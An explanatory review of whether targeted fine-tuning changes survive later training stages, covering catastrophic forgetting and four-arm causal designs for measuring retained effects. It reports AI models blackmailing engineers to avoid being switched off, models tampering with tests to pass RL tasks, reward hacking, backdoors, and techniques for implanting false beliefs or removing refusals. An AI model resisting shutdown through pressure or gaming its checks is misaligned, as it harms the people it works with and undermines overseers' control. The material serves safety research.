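# Whether the effects of targeted fine-tuning persist through later training

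## Training stages and targeted changes

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, in stages, each with its own data and objective. A targeted change is a modification that a developer makes in one stage to alter a specific behaviour, belief or skill. Later stages may keep, weaken, hide or strengthen the change. Most experiments that test which of these happens date from 2025 and 2026.

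Suppose a developer finds that its model sometimes blackmails an engineer in a fictional office where engineers are about to switch it off. The developer trains the model on examples of better conduct until the blackmail nearly stops, then trains it for some weeks on programming tasks, rewarding code that passes its tests. These tasks are unrelated to blackmail, but each one alters the model a little, so the developer has to find out before release whether the first training still has an effect. A low blackmail rate at the end would not show this, because the programming stage might have lowered the rate on its own. The developer needs to measure the retained effect, which is the difference between a model that had the first training and one that did not, after both have had the same later stage.

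*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained blackmail out of its Claude models and reports that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model trains on its own outputs. But that test used RL tasks aimed at harmlessness, which push in the same direction as the change. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested later training that was closer to programming. Four open-weight models kept 84% of their safety gains after helpfulness training on tool-use tasks, though these were not programming tasks and Plaut used a preference method instead of RL. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) covers only supervised training and leaves whether changes survive capability-focused RL as an important next question.

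### Weights, updates and checkpoints

A language model consists of a fixed program and a very long list of numbers, its weights. The largest model that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence presents in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has about 379 billion of them, which fill 758 gigabytes. Training changes the weights and leaves the program alone. At each step the program processes a batch of examples, and a loss function scores how far the result falls short of the objective. The gradient of that loss gives, for every weight, the direction in which the loss would rise. The update moves each weight a small distance the other way:

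θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the full list of weights, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. A checkpoint is a copy of θ saved at one point in training. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints from six models, covering every stage of their training.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of stages, each with a dataset D_i and an objective J_i, and each starting from the weights that the previous stage produced. Only the weights carry over, without the earlier data or any record of what each weight was for. Unless the developer mixes in some old data (replay) or penalises movement away from the starting checkpoint, nothing in the later objective protects the earlier change.

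### The usual order of stages

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good reference case because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data and checkpoints for every training stage.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. The model learns to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from those before it in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The loss is −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), which is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that came next. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage, and the K2-Horizon flagship on 15.1 trillion. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet an assistant.

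Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised material, such as code and mathematics, into general text. The phase is usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, followed by another 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. The boundary with post-training is blurred because some developers deliberately include assistant-like material in midtraining. Olmo's developers included instructions and reasoning traces, and K2's included records of agents using tools.

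Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage of post-training. It trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), SFT uses a much smaller dataset than pretraining and mostly elicits and formats abilities that the model already has. However, the amount of data varies enormously. The K2-Horizon flagship's SFT stage used 330 billion tokens, more than three times as many as Olmo 3's midtraining, and a stage that long could disturb much of what the model learned earlier.

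Preference training uses comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, developers reward outputs that people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), reaches a similar end without RL. Each training item is a triple: an input x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The loss for one triple is

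−log σ( β [ log p_θ(y⁺|x)/p_ref(y⁺|x) − log p_θ(y⁻|x)/p_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and p_ref is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model as it was when the stage began. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability, relative to the frozen copy, by more than the rejected one does. A lower β lets the model drift further from the copy. This matters for persistence, since the frozen copy already contains any earlier targeted change. Plaut used the safety-trained model as the reference during helpfulness training, and that anchor may account for part of the 84%.

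Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes last. It uses tasks without example answers, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises. The model attempts each task, an automatic check gives each attempt a reward R (based, for example, on whether the proof is valid or the tests pass), and training aims to maximise the average reward over these attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that RL therefore cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

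Real pipelines depart from this order. Developers often skip preference training when they build models for reasoning and agent work, according to *What Broke & Why*, and the Olmo developers also trained a variant by applying RL directly to the base model. The K2 Team put RL before SFT in its flagship model. It trained five specialists by RL from one midtrained checkpoint, merged their weights into a single model, and finished with SFT. For its smallest model, it alternated between RL on mathematics and RL on code for two rounds. Whether a change survives the later stage is therefore a different question for each pipeline, because that stage may be RL, SFT or a merge.

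Developers also choose how much of the model a stage can change. Full-weight fine-tuning updates every weight, which leaves the most room both to fit the new objective and to overwrite the effects of earlier stages.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16 (the shorter dimension of B and A), LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

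### Kinds of targeted change

The simplest targeted change is to train a behaviour in or out. To remove blackmail and similar misconduct, Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining to misbehave in situations much like the test. The average rate of misconduct over three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. They matched their best result with a dataset of just 3 million tokens in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Researchers may also train in a backdoor, which links a hidden trigger in the input to a particular output, to see what removes it.

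A second kind is an implanted fact, usually a false one, so that researchers can tell the new belief from anything the model learned in pretraining. The standard method is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). A language model writes many documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and commentary, that all take the fact for granted, and the target model then trains on them with the ordinary pretraining objective. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) generated 10,000 documents for each of 25 facts and trained a separate model on each set, in a single pass. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) tested what makes the method work by having Claude revise finished documents one feature at a time. Consistency between documents and clear reinforcement of the claim strengthened belief, while realism mattered much less. Whether the people and institutions in the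 documents were famous or invented made little difference.

The same method can teach a set of principles. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe Claude's values, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Documents also taught the constitution better than the same content in chat form. Their explanation is that models learn during pretraining to take in knowledge from documents, whereas a chat in which the assistant asserts unfamiliar things may teach the model that the assistant makes things up. Developers can also use such documents even earlier in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is motivated by the concern that ordinary pretraining text, which depicts many misbehaving AIs, already gives models a tendency to misbehave.

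Principles taught in this way may not change how later training affects a model. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers wrote about 56,000 documents, totaling about 200 million tokens, that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good conduct. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. They hoped this would keep a model that later learned to reward-hack from becoming misaligned in other ways, but it did not.

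Developers can also edit weights directly, without training the model that receives the change. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) studies one such edit, called grafting. Researchers train one checkpoint on documents, subtract its old weights from its new ones, and add the difference to another checkpoint of the same model, such as one that has already been through post-training. Grafting therefore adds the belief taught by the documents after the training stages that would normally follow it.

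### Catastrophic forgetting

The expectation that later training will damage the effects of earlier training predates language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit or a digit to one, until it knew them all. They then trained it on the 17 sums with two. French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five passes over the new ones, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. People forget old word pairs gradually as they learn new ones, but the network forgot the old sums abruptly. McCloskey and Cohen called this abrupt loss catastrophic interference, which is now more often called catastrophic forgetting.

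French traces the cause to "a single set of shared weights", the same feature that lets networks generalise. A model with two weights shows how this happens. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to answer 1 to the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5. If it is then trained to answer 0 to the input (1, 0), w₁ falls to 0 and w₂ stays at 0.5, because x₂ is zero. The model now gets the new input right, but its answer to the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would have given the right answer to both inputs, so the model had enough capacity. It lost the old answer because nothing in the new data required w₁ + w₂ to stay at 1.

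If the new input had been (1, −1), the old answer would not have changed, whatever the target, because every update would have raised one weight by as much as it lowered the other. Interference depends on overlap between what the new data use and what the old behaviour uses, so many early remedies tried to reduce that overlap. French also cites work by Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington in which interference disappeared once a network had first been trained on a broad sample of a highly structured domain. Pretraining does roughly the same for a language model.

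Modern models forget less than the 1989 network. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 post-trained models with their starting checkpoints, question by question, and counted answers that went from right to wrong beyond what guessing would explain. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, well below what earlier studies of sequential training had suggested. But the paper measured knowledge learned in pretraining, from trillions of tokens. A targeted change may be trained on only a few million, so we can't infer from these results that it would survive later training.

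Retention also depends on the type of update. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained an existing model on 20 billion more tokens of code, then tested abilities it had before. It scored 0.545 after full-weight training and 0.617 after LoRA. After training on mathematics, the two scores were almost equal, so LoRA does not always reduce forgetting. Many experiments on persistence, including Plaut's, use LoRA for the later stage to save memory, so their retention figures may be too high for a developer who updates every weight.

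### Who needs to know

Developers need to know whether a change will persist to decide when to make it and whether to make it again. They cannot tell from the score immediately after training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models with different amounts of a music dataset mixed in, then trained each on the music data until it stopped improving. All the models ended up performing about equally well on music. After further training on chemistry text, the models pretrained on more of the music data retained more of that performance.

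People who fine-tune a released model inherit changes that others made, and they often cannot repeat those changes because few developers publish their training data. They may also undo them by accident. Earlier work that Plaut reviews found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, though less than data chosen for that purpose does.

Safety evaluators face this problem whenever they test a version of a model other than the one released. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says it ran expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help) and some of its automated tests for biological weapons on an earlier version without harmlessness safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Anthropic expected the risk-relevant capabilities of the two versions to be "broadly similar" but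 did not compare them directly. The test results apply to the released model only to the extent that the training separating the two versions left the dangerous capabilities unchanged.

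## What it means for an effect to persist

Measuring how much of a targeted change has survived takes four scores on the same test. Write Y(c, s) for a model's score, where c is 1 if the model had the targeted change and 0 if it did not, and s is 1 if it had the later stage and 0 if it did not. For the developer in the blackmail example, Y(1, 0) is the blackmail rate just after the corrective training. Y(0, 1) is the rate of a model that skipped the corrective training and went straight to the programming tasks. Then

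immediate effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

retained effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

retention ratio = retained effect ÷ immediate effect

A ratio of 1 means the whole effect remains, and 0 means none of it does. If the change lowers the score, as with blackmail, both effects are negative, so the ratio is still positive.

Statisticians call the four scores potential outcomes, meaning the results that one subject would have under different treatments. A patient can have only one treatment, so medical researchers have to estimate the other outcomes from other patients. Developers can copy a checkpoint and train the copies differently, so they can measure all four scores, apart from chance variation between runs. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*) apply the same idea to single batches of pretraining text, although they had to estimate the missing outcome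 from one run. They define memorisation as how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict it. They call memorisation instantaneous at the step where the model trains on the text, persistent at any later step, and residual at the end of the run. Larger models memorised more and for longer.

The ratio also appears in research on people. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), participants who had talked with an AI had as large an advantage over a control group after 14 days as at the start, a retention ratio of 1.02.

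### Why a before-and-after reading misleads

Take an invented example in which a higher score is better.

| | Before the later stage | After the later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | 80% | 70% |
| Unchanged model | 40% | 65% |
| Difference | 40 points | 5 points |

The effect has fallen from 40 points to 5, a retention ratio of one eighth, because the unchanged model learned nearly the same thing in the later stage. A developer who tests only the changed model sees its score fall from 80 to 70 and may well wrongly conclude that seven eighths of the change survived.

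The retained effect minus the immediate effect is 5 − 40 = −35 points. Statisticians call this number the interaction of the change and the later stage, because it would be zero if the two simply added up. Rearranging the four scores gives the same number in another form:

[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] − [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] − [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

The right-hand side is the later stage's effect on the changed model minus its effect on the unchanged one, here −10 − 25 = −35. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Of the 35 points lost, 10 come from the changed model getting worse and 25 from the unchanged model getting better.

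In studies of people, too, an effect can fade because the comparison group changes. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) reanalysed a study in which AI dialogues corrected misconceptions about psychology, and concluded that a change in the difference between groups may come from the comparison group as well as from the treated one. *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements*, a follow-up of a British language programme for young children, found that the effect fell from 0.33 to 0.22 standard deviations. Both groups had improved, but the control children had improved more, perhaps because their schools were told of their difficulties and gave them extra help.

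Experiments on language models can go wrong in the same way. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five open-weight models, either to shorten their answers or to stop them refusing harmful requests. They found the direction in each model's internal activity that goes with the behaviour, then changed the weights to strengthen or remove that direction. They then gave the models ordinary SFT or RLHF. Their preservation score compares the final model with the original model before any later training. But they also gave unedited models the same training as a check, so a retention ratio can be calculated from their data too.

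| Case | Y(0, 0) | Y(1, 0) | Y(0, 1) | Y(1, 1) | Preservation | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length after RLHF, five-model average (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 95.9 | 59.4 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Answer length after RLHF, Llama-3.1-8B (tokens) | 169.8 | 85.1 | 131.3 | 77.4 | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| Refusal rate after SFT, SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 79% | 62% | −0.04 | 0.30 |

RLHF by itself shortened the unedited models' answers, and the preservation score counts that shortening as part of the edit's effect. This makes the edit to Llama-3.1-8B appear to have grown stronger, although it had lost more than a third of its effect. For SOLAR-10.7B, the score understates the edit's effect. After SFT, the edited model refused 17 points less often than the unedited model, whose refusal rate had risen to 79%. The edit looks completely reversed only when the edited model's rate is compared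 with the original 60%, which it slightly exceeded. Preservation is still a sensible measure for someone who only wants short answers and does not care what produced them.

### Scales, ceilings and small effects

How much of an effect remains can depend on how it is measured. In a second invented example, the changed model scores 50% and the unchanged one 20% before the later stage, and they score 95% and 80% after it. The gap in scores halves, from 30 percentage points to 15. But the changed model's advantage in relative failure rate grows, because it goes from failing about 63% as often as the unchanged model (50% against 80%) to failing 25% as often (5% against 20%).

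Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), capture this by stretching the ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts about as much as going from 50% to 68%. In log-odds, the gap rises from 1.39 to 1.56, a retention ratio of 1.12, compared with 0.5 in percentage points. The interaction also has opposite signs on the two scales.

Economists have the same difficulty with difference-in-differences, which assumes that two groups would have followed parallel trends without the treatment. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that trends parallel in the original units are generally not parallel in logarithms. According to *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020), the assumption holds under every increasing transformation of the outcome only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average.

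The choice of scale can change how much of an effect remains, but not whether any remains, because an increasing transformation cannot turn a gap of zero into a nonzero one or change which model scores higher. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many more conversations will go wrong, while log-odds are better for comparing effects near 0% or 100%. Readers can calculate both if researchers publish all four raw scores.

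Because scores cannot exceed 100%, a high score can also limit the effect that can be measured. In the second example, the unchanged model ends at 80%, so the retained effect cannot exceed 20 points and the ratio cannot exceed 0.67, however well the change lasted. In the first example, adding the two separate gains to the starting score would give 40 + 40 + 25 = 105%, so some negative interaction was unavoidable. A harder test can help by keeping scores further below 100%. At the low end, Feng and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy because their small models' accuracy was noisy and close to chance.

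The ratio also becomes unstable when the immediate effect is small. If that effect is 3 points, give or take 2, a retained effect of 3 points gives a ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 3. In the experiments by Glass and colleagues, the edit shortened Qwen3-14B's answers by only 14 tokens because they were already short. SFT then lengthened them by about 10 tokens, and the preservation score fell to 0.29. The edit had shortened Llama-3.1-8B's answers by 85 tokens, so the same 10-token increase would have removed about a tenth of the effect. This instability also affects averages across models. The five-model retention ratio for brevity after RLHF is 0.77 if one averages the lengths first, but 0.86 if one averages the five ratios.

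The ratio isn't meaningful when the immediate effect is close to zero or has the opposite sign from the retained effect. In the music experiments by Feng and colleagues, adding music data to pretraining had almost no immediate effect, so computing the ratio would mean dividing by a number near zero. When they instead kept the total amount of music data fixed, moving some of it into pretraining made the models worse at first and better later. The ratio is then negative, even though the move did what a developer would want. In such cases it is better to report the retained effect itself.

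### What can happen to an effect

The same ratio can result from quite different changes in the model. The table continues the first invented example, in which the changed model starts at 80% and the unchanged one at 40%.

| Outcome | Changed model afterwards | Unchanged model afterwards | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 40%, with no trace left | 40% | 0 |
| Masking | 40%, with a trace left | 40% | 0 |
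| Convergence | 70% | 65% | 0.125 |
| Amplification | 90% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Re-emergence | 40%, then 75% after another stage | 40% both times | 0, then 0.875 |

Erasure and masking give identical scores, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model or from how quickly it relearns the behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* calls erosion under later harmless training "wash-out", a term that covers both erasure and masking.

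In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning first masked knowledge and later erased it. They trained small models on strings from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules, whose share of the output fell from half to almost zero. Yet when an omitted rule appeared earlier in a string, the models still interpreted it and predicted what came next almost as well as possible. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the time until the behaviour disappears but quadruples the time until the underlying knowledge does. The models had learned this knowledge in pretraining, and a targeted change made with less training might disappear sooner.

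Convergence means that both arms end up with the same behaviour, which may not be the behaviour either started with. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter, and control models on unrelated text. They then trained both on assignments where following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice. When this later training was SFT, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% on assignments where the two motives conflict. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and both models usually chose profit.

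Later training can also amplify an effect, but this is rarer. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs. With synthetic documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. With supervised fine-tuning, it grew in one setting that began from 24 examples, but died out when the researchers added two more examples.

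DPO amplified traits reliably only when each round continued from the previous round's weights, with the model's latest answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if it rose at least 15 points out of 100 above its level in the first trained model. This compares scores only before and after further training, which is probably harmless here because a model without the trait would start with preferred and rejected answers that were alike, giving DPO nothing consistent to strengthen. A higher score did not always mean a stronger version of the same behaviour. One of the SFT models reached nearly the maximum score for luckiness by answering mostly in emojis.

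Re-emergence occurs when a behaviour that an earlier stage of training removed returns during later training that does not teach it. Most of the evidence comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget particular information. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on text in the same format as the forgotten material brought the information back even when the subjects were different, but text about the same subjects in a different format did not. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) also found that an erased concept could return after fine-tuning on unrelated ones. If a developer wanted the information gone, its return means that the targeted change has failed. The same process could also restore a safety behaviour that a later stage of training had masked.

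### Resistance to prompts

Papers also use "persistence" to mean that a model keeps its trained behaviour when prompted to abandon it. Arguing with a model or wrapping a harmful request in a role-play changes only the input, whereas later training changes the weights. A model could resist every such prompt at release and still lose the behaviour after an afternoon of fine-tuning. Another could keep refusing plain requests through months of further training but still comply with the same role-play that worked before.

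Baines and colleagues examine both kinds of persistence. One experiment tests how strongly the charter motive "persists" as the prompt makes the charter's choice more expensive. Models that had practised only on ambiguous assignments kept following the charter as the cost rose. When 2% of the practice examples favoured profit, models followed the charter much less as the cost rose. So later training can weaken resistance to prompts, and researchers can measure this by using resistance as the score Y in the four-way comparison.

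### If the later stage would have produced the behaviour anyway

Suppose that the developer's later stage includes tasks that teach models not to blackmail, and that the model with corrective training and the unchanged model both end with a blackmail rate of 2%. The retained effect is zero. But the corrected model hardly ever blackmailed during the later stage, so that stage had little to correct and may have left the earlier solution in place. The unchanged model had to learn not to blackmail from the new tasks. A retained effect of zero therefore does not show that the corrected model lost the targeted change.

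Philosophers call this the problem of redundant causes. David Lewis held that a cause is "something that makes a difference", and in 1973 he analysed causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) illustrates the difficulty with two assassins. One shoots a dictator, and the other, who was ready to fire, sees this and holds back. The first assassin plainly killed the dictator, even though the second would have killed him if she had not.

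On the counterfactual answer, the effect did not persist, because leaving out the corrective training would not have changed the final blackmail rate. A developer deciding whether to run that training again needs this answer, and can get it from the four scores without a theory of how the model works. However, the answer holds only for this later stage. If the developer drops the tasks about blackmail from it, the corrective training may matter again.

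The other answer is based on the mechanism. Lewis handled the assassins case by tracing the chain of events. The death depended on the bullet in flight, because the second assassin had already held back by then, and the bullet depended on the first assassin. A developer can try something similar with the finished model by disabling whatever the corrective training built. If blackmail returns, the model's good behaviour still depends on that training. Knowing this helps predict what the model will do after another stage of training. Equal scores are not enough to predict that, as the music experiments by Feng and colleagues showed.

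Lewis's chain of dependence fails in a harder case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. The bottle would have broken without any of the events between her throw and the breaking, because Billy's rock was also on its way. Similarly, a model could contain two mechanisms against blackmail, one from each stage of training, so that disabling either one alone would not change its behavior.

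Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that tests which disable one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes of a behaviour. Some models have backup components that take over when the main one fails. Mueller recommends disabling components in combination, and also activating normally inactive ones to see whether they produce the behaviour. But when Mueller wrote, nobody had shown that large language models contain components that are fully redundant while all are active. More often, the effects of several causes add up, so each cause can be detected.

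Lewis's later replies suggest two other experiments. The first is based on comparing Suzy's throw with an identical throw when Billy is absent. For the developer, this means repeating the later stage without the tasks about blackmail. In the second, the developer would check whether small changes to the cause change the details of the result. If the corrective training taught the model an unusual reason for refusing, and only the model trained that way still gave that reason, something from the training survived. Critics object that this test counts too many things as causes. Eating dinner can slow a poison and change how a victim dies, but few people would say that the dinner killed the victim. Similarly, a surviving turn of phrase is weak evidence that the training still governs what the model does. The charter models of Baines and colleagues sometimes quoted the charter in their reasoning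 and then chose profit anyway.

The original change can also remain in the weights after its effect has mostly gone. In the experiments by Glass and colleagues, SFT undid an average of 69% of the edit's effect on refusals but restored only about 1% of what the edit had removed from the weights. SFT had instead given the models another way to refuse.

The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the effect and the other is about the change. In the blackmail case the effect is gone, but the change may remain as latent retention, which ordinary behaviour tests do not show. A developer deciding whether to repeat the corrective training in the same pipeline needs to know about the effect. A developer who plans to remove the blackmail tasks from the later stage also needs to know about the change, because only the corrective training would then be keeping the rate at 2%.

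## Giving the same later training to changed and unchanged models

To measure the four scores, researchers need copies of one model that differ only in the targeted change. Each copy, together with the training it receives, is one arm of the experiment. For the developer in the blackmail example, the steps are:

1. Save a checkpoint just before the corrective training and make two copies of it.
2. Give one copy the corrective training and leave the other alone.
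3. Test both for blackmail, which gives Y(1, 0) and Y(0, 0).
4. Put both through the programming stage, with the same tasks, task order, learning rates and number of steps.
5. Test both at intervals during that stage and again at the end, which gives Y(1, 1) and Y(0, 1).

The third step is difficult when the change comes before post-training, because a base model cannot yet hold a conversation or use tools. Researchers can give it multiple-choice questions instead, or they can teach every model to chat before the first test. Kutasov and colleagues used chat training with two of their models, one trained on documents about Claude's constitution and one not. But chat training is itself later training, so it may erase part of the effect before the first test. The measured immediate effect would then be too small and the retention ratio too high.

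Testing both arms during the later stage shows whether the gap between them is closing, has levelled off or has reversed, which a developer needs to know before making that stage longer. These tests also help when the change affects how fast the model learns. If the corrected model learns programming more slowly, it will have learned less of it than the unchanged model after 1,000 steps. The developer can check whether this affects the comparison by comparing the arms at equal programming scores as well as at equal steps.

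In DPO, even the objective differs slightly between the changed and unchanged models, because only the changed model's frozen reference model contains the change. A real pipeline would work this way too, so there is usually no reason to alter this setup for the experiment.

### What each control rules out

Giving the later training to an unchanged model shows what that training does by itself. The effect can be large even when the training data look irrelevant. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on documents that favour compassion towards animals, and tested it with 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management. A base model that had not been trained on these documents improved from 10.2% to between 17% and 20% after training on ordinary instruction data. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think this is because the model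 had become better at following instructions.

But this untouched arm has had less training than the changed one. Corrective training on millions of tokens also moves the weights in ways unrelated to blackmail, and it may damage some of what the model learned before. Researchers can control for this with a placebo arm trained on the same number of tokens of neutral data. Baines and colleagues used unrelated documents from a standard training mixture. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a closer match, documents about urban density that went through the same pipeline. The animal model scored 55.7% on the animal test, and the urban-density model scored 44.8%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh would still like to add arms trained on random documents and on documents about human welfare.

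The closer placebo rules out more alternative explanations, because synthetic documents differ from ordinary text in style as well as in subject. The model that writes them also matters, so a good placebo is written by the same model as the documents being tested. Using identical templates, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that a model trained on animal documents scored 46.7% when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had written them, 38.4% when Claude Haiku 4.5 had, and 37.3% when Grok-4-Fast had, with one training run each.

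Researchers can easily forget to match the number of training tokens between models. When Baines and colleagues compared SFT with RL, their charter model had trained on 190 million tokens and the control on only 50 million. The differences they found between these models may therefore partly reflect the extra training. The comparison between SFT and RL is more reliable because both started from the same pair of models.

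When an intervention has several parts, the comparison arm should have all but one of them. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to stop a 120-billion-parameter model from picking up bad behaviors during later training. They trained it on documents explaining that AIs may misbehave inside a "quarantine" context, which they marked with an invented token. They then fine-tuned it to give dangerous advice, using a system prompt that placed it in this context, and tested it without that prompt.

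The system prompt alone might have limited the damage, so another model received the same prompts but no training on the documents. It gave risky advice on 49% of new questions, against 21% for a model trained on documents covering several kinds of unsafe behaviour, so the prompt alone does not explain the benefit. The models also differed in how the marker was tokenized, as several ordinary tokens in the comparison model and as a single new token in the other.

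An arm trained in the opposite direction tests whether the content of the change matters or only its subject. Documents about AIs that behave well may improve a model because it learns to imitate them, or because it has read a great deal about AI safety and now notices when a question concerns it. In the second case, documents about AIs that behave badly should help as well. Let A be the score of the arm trained on good examples, M the score of the arm trained on bad ones, and B the score of the untouched arm. If the two sets of documents push equally hard in opposite directions, then

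direction effect = (A − M) ÷ 2

topic effect = (A + M) ÷ 2 − B

The topic effect also includes anything that the extra training does regardless of subject. Replacing the untouched arm with a placebo removes that part.

Researchers also need to check that the changed and unchanged models have similar general ability, so they give them all standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model too damaged to understand a two-option question picks the bad option half the time, so damage moves scores on these questions towards 50%.

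If the programming stage includes lessons against blackmail, it may erode the corrective training and then teach the same behaviour again. Repeating the stage without those lessons shows whether unrelated training erodes the change. A developer who plans to keep the lessons also needs to test the full stage, as Kutasov and colleagues did in their RL test, which included harmlessness tasks.

| Control | Rival explanation | Sign that the rival is right |
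|---|---|---|
| Untouched arm | The later stage produces the behaviour anyway | The untouched arm ends at the same score as the changed arm |
| Placebo arm with the same number of tokens | Any extra training of this length and style has the effect | The placebo arm moves as far as the changed arm |
| Arm trained in the opposite direction | The subject matters and the message does not | Both arms move the same way |
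| General capability tests | The training damaged one of the models | One arm does much worse, and its other scores drift towards chance |
| Later stage without related data | The later stage taught the behaviour again | The effect disappears once those data are gone |

### Why two arms cannot share their RL data

The changed and unchanged models train on the same examples in SFT, but they can't in RL because each model generates its own. In RL, a policy is a model's way of choosing what to do. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) distinguishes off-policy methods, which learn from a fixed dataset or another source's outputs, from on-policy methods, which keep training on outputs from the model being trained.

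Suppose the uncorrected model sometimes passes a programming task by tampering with the tests, while the corrected model writes honest code. RL then reinforces tampering in the first model and honest coding in the second. By the end, the models may differ in how often they blackmail partly because of the corrective training and partly because of what each model practised afterwards. For RL, "the same later stage" can only mean the same tasks, scoring and settings.

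This creates two versions of the retained effect. Let D(1) be the attempts that the changed model makes during RL and D(0) those that the unchanged model makes, and let the second entry in Y now stand for the data used in the later stage. Then

total effect = Y(1, D(1)) − Y(0, D(0))

fixed-data effect = Y(1, d) − Y(0, d)

where d is a single set of attempts that both arms train on. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the second quantity the controlled direct effect. The two are equal when the later stage is SFT on a fixed dataset, because the change then has no influence on the data.

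*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains the difference between total and direct effects using a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. A health service needs to know the total effect, which is how much good the drug does given how people actually use aspirin. A doctor deciding whether patients on the drug should take aspirin needs to know the drug's effect at a fixed dose of aspirin, including none. In RL, the model's own attempts correspond to the aspirin.

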